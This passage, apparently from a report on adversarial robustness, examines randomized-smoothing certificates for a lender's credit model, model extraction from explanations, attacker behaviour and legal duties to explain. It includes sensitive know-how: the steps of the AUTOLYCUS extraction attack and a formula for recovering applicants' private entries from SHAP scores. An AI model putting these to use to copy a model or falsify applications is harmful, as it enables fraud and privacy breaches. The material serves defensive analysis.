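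A feature without noise gets no protection from the certificate. The lender can treat such features as fixed and apply the theorem to the rest, but the guarantee then holds only if the fixed features keep their current values. This could still be useful if, for example, the lender adds noise only to the entries that applicants fill in themselves and leaves the credit bureau's repayment history unchanged.

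Uneven noise can move the certificate without making the model any harder to fool. Take a linear model that approves an application when $x_1 + x_2$ is above some threshold, and an applicant who clears the threshold by 1. Noise pushes the total up as often as down, so the majority vote is always the same as the model's ordinary decision. In truth, either feature alone can fall by up to 1 before the decision changes. These are the falls that smoothing certifies:

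| Noise on feature 1 | Noise on feature 2 | Certified for feature 1 alone | Certified for feature 2 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.20 |

Both rows describe the same decisions. Reducing the noise on feature 2 brings the certificate for feature 1 closer to its true limit, but moves the certificate for feature 2 further from its own. Smoothing does change the decisions of a more flexible model, because the vote removes odd answers that the model gives only in small regions.

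A certificate for one variable can also hide a weakness in another. Smoothing usually requires training the model with the same noise that is added at prediction time. In the earlier example, training with noise on monthly income alone made the lender's model switch all of its weight to annual income. The certificate for monthly income would be as large as sampling allows, even though a lie about annual income had become twice as effective.

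### What the noise costs

More noise widens the certificate only if the base classifier still recognises most of the noisy copies. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues classified 67% of ordinary photographs correctly with $\sigma = 0.25$, 57% with 0.5 and 44% with 1. With $\sigma = 0.25$, 49% were both correct and certified to a radius of 0.5, and with $\sigma = 1$, 12% were both correct and certified to a radius of 3. A radius of 1 covers changing one colour value from black to full brightness, or changing 1,000 values by 8 of the 255 brightness levels each.

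Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. A prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds because it used only 100 noisy copies of the photograph. With that many copies, the procedure abstained on 12% of photographs. A loan model with a few dozen inputs would run much faster.

The variables in the lender's second chart may be hard to smooth. Noise on months in the job would move more applicants into the region where the lender has few records. The base model's votes there could be erratic, which lowers $p_A$ and shrinks the certificate. Cohen and colleagues address a similar problem in images by adding noise to the training data too, since noisy images are unlike anything in a clean training set. For the lender, that would mean the same noise augmentation as before, with the same drawback for honest applicants.

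Normal noise also works poorly for categorical variables. Suppose a form records the type of employment as three yes-or-no entries, one set to 1 and the others to 0. A noisy copy might have 0.7 for "employed" and 0.4 for "self-employed", which no real form could contain. Switching from one type to another changes two entries by 1 each, an $\ell_2$ distance of 1.41. With $\sigma = 0.5$, certifying a prediction against one such switch would require the model to give the same prediction for more than 99.7% of noisy copies.

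Randomly deleting features avoids this problem. *EnsembleSHAP* describes a procedure in which the base model receives a random group of $k$ of the $d$ features, with the others replaced by a special value such as "[MASK]". The final prediction is the majority vote over many such groups. The certificate covers changes of any size to a limited number of features.

The guarantee comes from counting groups. If the attacker changes $r$ features, the share of groups with at least one of them is

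$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{d-r}{k}\bigg/\binom{d}{k}$$

The votes of the other groups stay the same. At worst, the winning class loses a share $\Delta$ of the votes and the runner-up gains it, so the prediction is safe if the original lead was more than $2\Delta$. On a form with 20 entries and groups of four, one false entry appears in 20% of groups, so the winner needs a lead of more than 40 percentage points. Two false entries appear in 37% of groups, which raises the required lead to 74 points. Using groups of two would lower the required lead for two false entries to 39 points, but each vote would come from a model that uses only two of the 20 entries.

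The lender could apply this method to chosen variables by randomly deleting only the applicant's own statements and always keeping the credit bureau's records. The certificate would cover only the applicant's statements, but the votes would probably agree more often because every group would include the reliable records.

### How researchers have set the noise levels

Papers that use a separate noise level for each pixel have reported large gains over uniform noise. ANCER starts from the best uniform noise for one image, then searches for the pixel-by-pixel levels that give the ellipsoid the largest volume while keeping it at least as wide as the original ball in every direction. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (Hong and Hong, 2022) instead trains a small neural network that takes an image and outputs a noise level and an offset for each pixel. The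 offset is a fixed amount added to the pixel before the noise. The network trains together with the classifier to try to keep noisy copies easy to classify while holding the lowest noise level near a target.

The successor to that method, UCAN, comes from Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*. It extends the theory to other kinds of noise and other norms, and sets the noise in three ways:

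- a fixed pattern, with less noise in the centre of the picture than at the edges;
- one learned pattern for a whole dataset;
- a separate pattern for each image, from a neural network like the one in the earlier method.

The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, the share of test images that a method classifies correctly with at least the stated $\ell_2$ radius. All the uneven methods in it set the noise separately for each image.

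| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 43% | 22% | 14% |
| ANCER | 77% | 53% | 31% |
| Hong and Hong's noise network | 68% | 55% | 45% |
| UCAN | 81% | 77% | 73% |

The ANCER figures are its best at these radii. UCAN's comparison table lists lower ANCER figures from a different set of networks, such as 34% at a radius of 1.0, although the percentage gains beside them seem to be calculated from the better results. UCAN's largest reported gain, 182.6%, is a rise from 23% to 65% at a radius of 2.25. On ImageNet its advantage is smaller, and at a radius of 1.5 it does worse than ANCER, with 53% against 58%.

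Some of the improvement comes from adapting the noise to each image rather than to each pixel. Eiras and colleagues tested both steps on the same type of network. At a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 51% with one noise level for all images and pixels, 62% with one level per image, and 77% with a level for each pixel of each image.

These experiments don't test the proposal by Deng and colleagues, because none of the three methods takes its noise levels from an uncertainty attribution. The methods also tend to add less noise to the variables that an attacker is likely to target, which are the ones Deng and colleagues want to smooth. Hong and colleagues, for example, reduce the noise in the regions that matter most to the classifier, because noise there does the most damage to accuracy. The certificate is then narrowest for the pixels an attacker would most like to change.

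Measuring a certificate by its volume rewards adding noise to features the model ignores. Unlimited noise on such a feature does not reduce accuracy and makes the ellipsoid arbitrarily large, but it does not prevent any attack. The $\ell_2$ radius is a stricter measure because it depends on the lowest noise level of any feature. In the earlier example, with noise of 0.5 and 0.1, the largest ball that fits inside the ellipsoid has a radius of 0.13. A radius for all features can therefore be much smaller than the limits certified for the chosen ones, so a lender should report the limit for each entry.

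UCAN's results for fixed and dataset-wide patterns are the most relevant to a lender who wants to choose the noise levels once and keep them. Both patterns gave larger ellipsoids, but the dataset-wide pattern improved certified accuracy at a given radius only modestly. The fixed pattern improved it slightly at best and reduced it on CIFAR-10. Eiras and colleagues also warn that a fixed uneven pattern can do much worse than uniform noise for some inputs, since directions that are safe around one image may be dangerous around another.

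A direct test of the proposal would set each variable's noise level using uncertainty scores, then importance scores, then random scores, with the same set of noise levels each time. It would compare accuracy and the certified change for each variable, then run a sparse attack that can change any features.

### Noise levels that depend on the input

The theorem assumes that the noise added to the original input and to the attacked input has the same distribution. If the noise level depends on the input, an attacker who changes the input also changes the noise distribution, and the usual formula can certify a radius that is too large.

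This can fail badly on a CIFAR-10 image. The image has 3,072 colour values, so the length of a noise vector is nearly constant for a given $\sigma$. It is about 27.7, give or take 0.35, when $\sigma = 0.5$, and about 24.9 when $\sigma = 0.45$. A base classifier could in principle label a noisy copy "cat" if it is more than 26.3 from the original image and "dog" otherwise. With $\sigma = 0.5$ at the original image, the classifier labels more than 99.99% of noisy copies "cat", and the usual formula gives a certified radius of over 1.8. But if a tiny change to the image lowers $\sigma$ to 0.45, the classifier labels almost every noisy copy "dog".

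Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, work out how much the noise level may vary between inputs. When the levels differ, the worst-case classifier has a spherical boundary instead of a flat one, and the permitted variation shrinks as the number of features grows. For a CIFAR-10 image with $p_A = 0.999$, no certificate can cover a neighbouring input whose noise level is below 95.3% of the original, however close it is. For ImageNet the limit is 99.4%. In practice the levels must be closer still, because the certified radius at these limits is zero.

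The restriction is much milder for short forms. By the same reasoning, with four entries and $p_A = 0.9$, the noise at a neighbouring input can drop to about 56% of the original level, compared with 97.3% for CIFAR-10.

Súkeník and colleagues also give a valid method. If the logarithm of the noise level never changes faster than a known rate $r$ per unit of distance, the user can work out the highest and lowest noise levels possible at each distance and certify a prediction only where it holds for both. Their tests used rates of 0.01 and 0.02, so the noise level could change by only about 1% or 2% over a distance of 1. The method did better than a constant noise level when the noise was low but generally did worse at $\sigma = 0.5$, and it did not significantly change ordinary accuracy.

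Súkeník and colleagues call the results of several earlier methods that tune the noise for each input, including ANCER, untrustworthy. Eiras and colleagues acknowledge the problem and address it by keeping a memory of each region the system has certified, so that a later input in the same region cannot get a conflicting answer. In their experiments, the system abstained whenever two regions overlapped. The memory can make answers depend on the order in which inputs arrive. Súkeník and colleagues point out that with a similar scheme, a face-recognition camera at a secure building would need to keep one memory for its whole working life, because restarting the memory would expose earlier predictions to attack.

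Hong and colleagues argue that UCAN needs no memory because it computes the noise from the clean input and uses the same noise for every altered version. The theorem therefore holds for a classifier that already has the clean input. A deployed system receives only the attacker's altered input, so it would have to compute the noise from that input, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

The offsets make this gap more serious. A noise network could, for example, recognise a clean picture of a cat and add a strong pattern that signals "cat". The classifier could then label the image from the pattern alone, so as long as the pattern stayed the same, almost no change to the picture would alter the answer. The certificate would be very large, but an attacker could defeat the system by changing the picture so that the noise network added the wrong pattern. Hong and colleagues report large offsets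 in their per-image patterns. Their results don't show how much of the gain comes from this effect, but the figures for per-image noise can't be taken as the robustness of a system in use.

Noise levels set from a chart of Watson's or Chau's scores would change when a fraudster changed the application. Noise levels set from Deng's score would be the same for every applicant, so the ordinary certificate would hold. Deng's score is less useful to an attacker and better suited to this defence because it lacks detail about single applications.

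### Results that seem to disagree

An attack would contradict the theorem only if it changed the smoothed classifier's answer with a perturbation inside the certified radius, under the same noise distribution throughout, and did so more often than sampling error allows. Several recent results seem to be evidence for or against smoothing but do not meet these conditions.

*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to smoothing chosen variables in practice. The models it tests predict where a car will go from the car's recent movements, and a self-driving car could use these predictions to plan its route. An attacker tries to mislead the models by driving slightly differently. As a defence, the researchers averaged the predictions for 20 noisy copies of the car's recent movements.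 They added the noise either to the recorded positions or to the control inputs, such as acceleration, that determine those positions.

These are the average errors of two prediction models, in metres, on recordings from German roundabouts. The noise level was 0.25 metres, and the attack could move the recorded path by up to 0.25 metres.

| Noise added to | Trajectron++, no attack | Trajectron++, attacked | ADAPT, no attack | ADAPT, attacked |
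|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.12 | 4.99 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Positions | 0.34 | 1.41 | 1.50 | 1.58 |
| Controls | 0.53 | 2.82 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Positions, also in training | 0.30 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| Controls, also in training | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

The better choice of variables depended on the model. Without retraining, noise on positions worked better for Trajectron++, but for ADAPT it more than doubled the error under attack. Too much noise could also be worse than none. With a noise level of 1 metre on the controls and no retraining, the error of Trajectron++ under the same attack rose to 10.6 metres.

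With smoothing, the error of Trajectron++ on the roundabouts without an attack at least doubled in every version, although the paper's summary says that smoothing doesn't compromise accuracy when there is no attack. It is unclear whether the attack took the averaging into account. If it targeted only the original model, an adaptive attack might do better.

These results neither confirm nor contradict the theorem by Cohen and colleagues, which concerns a classifier's majority answer. Related guarantees exist for averaged numerical predictions, but Schumann and colleagues leave them to future work. Neither kind of guarantee implies that smoothing will make predictions more accurate. A smoothed model can be stable but wrong. For example, when ADAPT is smoothed with noise on positions, its error is already large before the attack, which raises it by only 0.08 metres.

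The theorem's guarantee that the answer will not change doesn't protect against the attack in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, which had to change only the model's confidence score and leave its answer exactly the same. The attack was meant to mislead a system that accepts confident answers and rejects the rest. With a threshold that let through 10% of wrong answers before the attack, such a system accepted up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected.

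Smoothing can protect a confidence score to some extent. Cohen and colleagues cite a more general result for any score between 0 and 1. If the average score over the noisy copies is $h$, a change of $\ell_2$ length $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ cannot push that average below $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(h) - \lVert\delta\rVert_2/\sigma)$. With an average of 0.9, $\sigma = 0.25$ and a change of length 0.25, the average stays above 0.61. But the attack could change every colour value by 8/255, which for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels allows a length of about 12. Even with $\sigma = 1$, the lower bound is then practically zero, so an attack of this size could succeed against a smoothed score without contradicting the guarantee.

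An attacker might also change an input enough to leave the certified region and reach a place where the model is stable but wrong. The system would then certify the wrong answer. This spoofed certificate is mathematically correct but misleading, because it guarantees only that inputs near the attacked one get the same answer.

The theorem limits how small a change an attacker can use to spoof a certificate. With fixed noise levels, two certified regions with different answers cannot overlap. If the original application is a rejection with a certified radius of 0.64 and the false one is an approval with a radius of 0.5, they must be at least 1.14 apart. Spoofing is therefore easiest for inputs that originally had little or no certified radius. A lender would be wrong to treat a large radius as a sign of honesty, since a fraudster can aim for one.

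Hong and Hong tested part of this scenario by attacking ImageNet photographs with PGD before certifying them, changing each colour value by up to 16/255. With uniform noise, the share of photographs certified correctly to a radius of 1 fell from 33% to 19%. With their noise network it fell from 49% to 30%, a slightly smaller proportional loss. They didn't report how many of the attacked photographs received a certificate for a wrong class. The perturbation could have a total length of up to 24, far beyond what the original certificates covered, since sampling capped the certified radius with uniform noise at about 3.8.

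An attacker can still make the system abstain with a change inside the certified radius. The theorem guarantees that the right class keeps the largest share of the votes, but its lead can become so small that a few hundred noisy copies aren't enough to identify it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the winning class keeps a clear lead. For the lender, the harm depends on what happens to undecided applications. If an analyst checks them, a fraudster gains little, but if the system falls back on the unsmoothed model, the fraudster can force it to use a model the certificate doesn't cover.

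## Who can see explanations of deployed models

A fraudster can use the lender's charts only after seeing them or producing something similar. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations and identifies five ways attackers obtain those explanations. The attackers use them to copy a model, find out whose records were in its training data, or reconstruct someone's private data. The review leaves out adversarial examples, so it is evidence about who can get an explanation and what the explanation reveals, but not about how well it would guide a fraudster in falsifying an application.

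### Five routes to an explanation

| Route | In the loan example | Would withholding the chart help? |
|---|---|---|
| The system releases it | Every applicant gets a chart with the decision | Yes |
| The attacker computes it from predictions | A fraudster submits many versions of one application and compares the answers | No, the lender would have to limit the predictions |
| A report leaks | Someone steals another applicant's chart | Only if the lender doesn't store the chart |
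| Privileged access | An employee runs the explainer on the lender's own systems | No, this depends on staff permissions |
| A published summary | The lender publishes a simple model that imitates the real one | Only before publication |

The biggest weakness of keeping explanations secret is that attackers can compute their own from the model's predictions. Oksuz and colleagues cite attacks on image classifiers that returned no explanations, in which the attackers did this and still gained part of the advantage that explanations provide. The lender's uncertainty chart would be harder to rebuild. If the system returns only "approve" or "reject", a fraudster can still find out which entries change the answer, but has no uncertainty figure to explain.

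A leaked chart is mainly a danger to the person it describes. In a linear model, an attacker who has learned an entry's weight $w_i$ and average $b_i$ from other applications can reverse the earlier formula for SHAP scores and solve for the entry itself:

$$x_i = b_i + \frac{\phi_i}{w_i}$$

If the weight is 0.5, the average is 0 and the score is $-0.5$, the entry must be $-1$. The review reports that entries can be recovered exactly in this way for linear regression, and approximately from explanations produced by Google, Microsoft and IBM services. The lender should therefore protect stored charts as carefully as the applications.

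The usual labels for attackers do not capture these differences well. For attacks on predictive models, the March 2025 adversarial machine learning taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies an attacker's knowledge as white-box, grey-box or black-box. Oksuz and colleagues argue that "black-box" on its own is too vague, since it can describe a system that returns only a decision or one that returns exact gradients while hiding its parameters.

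### Copying the model

An outsider with a good copy of the lender's model can compute gradients on the copy and test false applications in private. The NIST taxonomy classifies copying a model, known as model extraction, as a privacy attack and notes that it is often a step towards stronger attacks.

To measure what an explanation adds, Oksuz and colleagues compare the same attack with and without it:

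$$\Delta_{\text{XAI}} = M(A \mid o, e, K, Q) - M(A \mid o, K, Q)$$

Here $M$ is the success of attack $A$, $o$ is the model's prediction, $e$ is the explanation, $K$ is what the attacker already knows and $Q$ is the number of queries. Many studies change the attack method or the query strategy at the same time, so their gains can't all come from the explanation.

Exact gradients are the most useful explanations for copying a model. A single gradient reveals every weight of a linear model. In one experiment described in the review, a copy of a network for handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after ten gradient queries, whereas copying from labels alone took 1,000 queries. Each gradient contains 784 numbers, one per pixel, so the attacker received far more information per query. With larger image networks, using gradients still reduced the number of queries about tenfold.

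A study with a cleaner comparison found smaller benefits. It trained some copies on predictions alone and others on predictions and importance maps. Adding the maps raised accuracy by about 1.3 percentage points on handwritten digits and 9.3 points on CIFAR-10.

The lender's importance chart is closest to the explanations in an earlier attack. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2023), in *AUTOLYCUS*, assumed that the attacker sees only the predicted class and a LIME or SHAP explanation. The attack works as follows:

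1. Submit a record and read off its most important features, usually the top three.
2. Change those features to make new records. LIME supplies thresholds to cross, while with SHAP the attacker has to choose the size and direction of each change.
3. Submit the new records and repeat until the query budget runs out.
4. Train a copy on all the records and the classes that the system returned.

One target was a logistic regression that classifies breast tumours from 30 measurements. After 100 queries with SHAP explanations, the attacker's copy agreed with the target on 99.2% of test cases. But the attacker started with five real records from each class, and copies trained on those records alone did fairly well on this dataset. The experiment also had no comparison with 100 random queries, so it doesn't show how much the explanations helped.

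If the system had returned exact probabilities, the attacker wouldn't have needed explanations. In logistic regression, the logarithm of the odds is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. A model with 30 features has 31 unknowns, so an attacker can solve for all of them with 31 suitable queries. For simple models like this one, explanations help an attacker most when the system hides its probabilities.

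More complex targets were harder to copy. For a decision tree trained on census records, agreement reached 93.7% after 1,000 queries. On a set of mushroom records, SHAP explanations gave little improvement over the starting records for most types of model. The attack was useless on images, where a single pixel's score is almost no help in making an informative new picture.

High agreement also doesn't guarantee that the copy has the right gradients. Like the two networks in the earlier example with monthly and annual income, a copy could match the lender's decisions on honest applications and still have gradients that point the fraudster in the wrong direction. Its uncertainty would be even less reliable, because the disagreement among several copies depends on which applications the attacker submitted, not on which customers are missing from the lender's data.

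The email-security company Proofpoint included spam scores in message headers, and researchers used them to build a copy of its spam model. According to the US vulnerability entry quoted in Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), insights from the copy could help an attacker write emails that get better scores. Proofpoint replied that the copied score was intermediate, that it updated its spam rules every five minutes, and that most customers also used a second engine. It rated the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10.

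The headers contained scores, not explanations, so withholding explanations would not have prevented the copying. Proofpoint told customers they could remove the header without making the product less effective.

### What real attackers do

No criminal in the field studies below is known to have used an explanation or an uncertainty score to evade a deployed model. The studies concern phishing and malware, so they provide little evidence about loan fraud.

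For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none involving adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found simple tricks that phishers have used for decades.

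This shows that attackers can make a model uncertain without knowing anything about its uncertainty. It is weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients, because the researchers looked only at pages that left the detector unsure. The earlier experiments found that a strong attack often leaves the model confident in its wrong answer, and the sample would have excluded such pages.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in a larger study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*. They ran seven detectors on 451,514 phishing pages and examined 6,000 failures by hand. Many of the pages had no logo, a recoloured logo or no login form. One page showed "facebook" in capitals and a different font. Ji and colleagues had retrained these research detectors, so the phishers may not have been trying to evade them, and some may just have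 made careless pages.

The most likely reason attackers prefer simple methods is that they take less time and money. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted theirs last. Apruzzese and colleagues report that both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing, and argue that time can matter more to an attacker than the number of queries. They also quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos as saying that the expensive part is building a tool to produce varied attacks, not optimising an adversarial example. AI tools that write code may since have made that part cheaper.

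Gradients can help an attacker when they are easy to obtain. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Gmail's malware filter with Google's permission. The filter uses a model called Magika to identify each attachment's file type and send it to a suitable scanner. Google had published Magika, and Gmail used the same parameters, so outsiders had white-box access to the deployed model. The attack used gradients to list promising replacements for individual bytes, tried random choices from the list and kept the best.

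Changing 13 bytes caused Magika, Google's file-type classifier, to misidentify 90% of malware samples, which could send them to the wrong scanner. Google then deployed a defended version, and a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed against it 20% of the time. An attacker would have learned very little from an importance chart for Magika beyond what the published parameters already revealed.

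The absence of known criminal cases is only weak evidence that attackers don't use explanations. A false debt figure looks the same whether the fraudster chose it using an explanation or by guessing, so an investigator would need the fraudster's notes or query history to know which. Companies also keep their detection systems closed to researchers. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

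Company secrecy can also make explanations rarer. Facebook's spam filter has four layers, several of which do not depend on deep learning, and the early ones aim to block attacks that send many queries. The filter also responds after a delay. A spammer may not know that a model made the decision, and may not receive a chart explaining it.

### Duties to explain

An applicant who knows that a debt entry led to a rejection can check the entry and challenge a mistake. An auditor can use explanations to see whether the model relies on a feature that the lender shouldn't use. Several laws therefore require lenders to explain their decisions, so a bank can't withhold explanations from applicants as Facebook can from spammers.

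Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation when a decision based on a listed high-risk AI system has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The Act makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, so a lender could have to explain its credit model but not its fraud detector.

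It is unclear when this right takes effect. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) says that the 2026 amendments left the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 unchanged. Article 86 is outside the chapter that sets the rules for high-risk systems, which suggests that it already applies. But according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date for listed high-risk systems, including those that control access to essential services, is 2 December 2027. A lender could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until then.

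European data-protection law gives people a right to learn the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data in an automated decision. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this in February 2025, in a case about a credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how much different data would have changed the result.

This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which gives a similar input with a different outcome. Such explanations are among the most useful for copying a model. In the review by Oksuz and colleagues, one attack used them with 1,000 queries to build a copy that agreed with a census-income model about 93% of the time. Other attacks recovered decision trees exactly. A rejected applicant who gets one such explanation learns much less about the model, but may learn exactly which false answer would have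 led to approval.

US law requires less detail. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that rejects an applicant must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. According to the official commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone. A notice may therefore give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that it was too short.

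The same notice helps both honest applicants and fraudsters, but it is of little use to a fraudster if the lender verifies the entries it lists.

Neither Article 86 nor the US rules mention a chart of what made the model uncertain, so the lender can probably show its second chart only to staff and auditors and still meet its duties to applicants.

### Showing less

Instead of publishing a full chart or no explanation, a lender could publish coarser scores, add noise, limit queries or give more detail to auditors than to applicants. Researchers have measured how some of these options affect copying and privacy, but those measurements don't show how much harder the options make it to falsify an application.

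A short list of reasons omits the exact scores that would let an attacker calculate a linear model's weights, but it can still help with a sparse attack, which changes only a few inputs. A form with 20 entries has 190 pairs that a fraudster could falsify, while four listed reasons give only six pairs to try first. If the best pair is among those six, the fraudster avoids most of the search.

Oksuz and colleagues explain that rounding the probabilities or the strength of the explanation has no effect on the *AUTOLYCUS* attack, because it uses only the predicted class, the order of the features and LIME's thresholds. When they added noise to the thresholds, the copied models became slightly better because the attacker got more varied records. Much stronger noise produced impossible thresholds, which would harm honest users more than the attacker.

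An attacker who can repeat a query can also average out fresh noise. If the lender adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 to each score, averaging the scores from 16 identical requests reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.1. Using the same noise every time prevents this, but fixed noise didn't stop *AUTOLYCUS* either.

Other results depend on what the defender wants to protect:

| Change to the explanation or model | What it protects | Measured effect |
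|---|---|---|
| Small perturbations of image explanations | The model, from copying | Accuracy of the copy changed by at most 0.65 percentage points |
| Counterfactuals with formal privacy protection | The model, from copying | Copying fell towards the level without counterfactuals |
| Clipping, masking and noise | The identity of people in the training data | Leakage fell by 46.5% to 95% |
| Synthetic data, private training or noise | Applicants' sensitive attributes | Risk fell by 49.47% at best |

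The first three results come from the review by Oksuz and colleagues. The last comes from *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Dara and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether an attacker could infer a sensitive attribute from an explanation. Neither of the last two results is evidence of protection against fraud, because a method that hides an applicant's race may leave the importance of debt fully visible.

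Query limits are useful because they also restrict attackers who compute their own explanations. But according to the review, attackers can spread queries over many identities, and an attack that uses few queries can look like ordinary use. A lender that checks identity before each full application limits queries by doing so, but an anonymous online calculator that gives instant answers from the same model would remove that limit.

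The proposal to give auditors more detail is mostly untested. The review recommends restricting who can open stored reports, keeping the reports for a limited time and logging access. Auditors would need access to the model as well as the charts, since a dishonest lender can design a model whose explanations hide its use of race or gender. With that access, a compromised auditor's account would be as useful to a fraudster as an insider at the lender.
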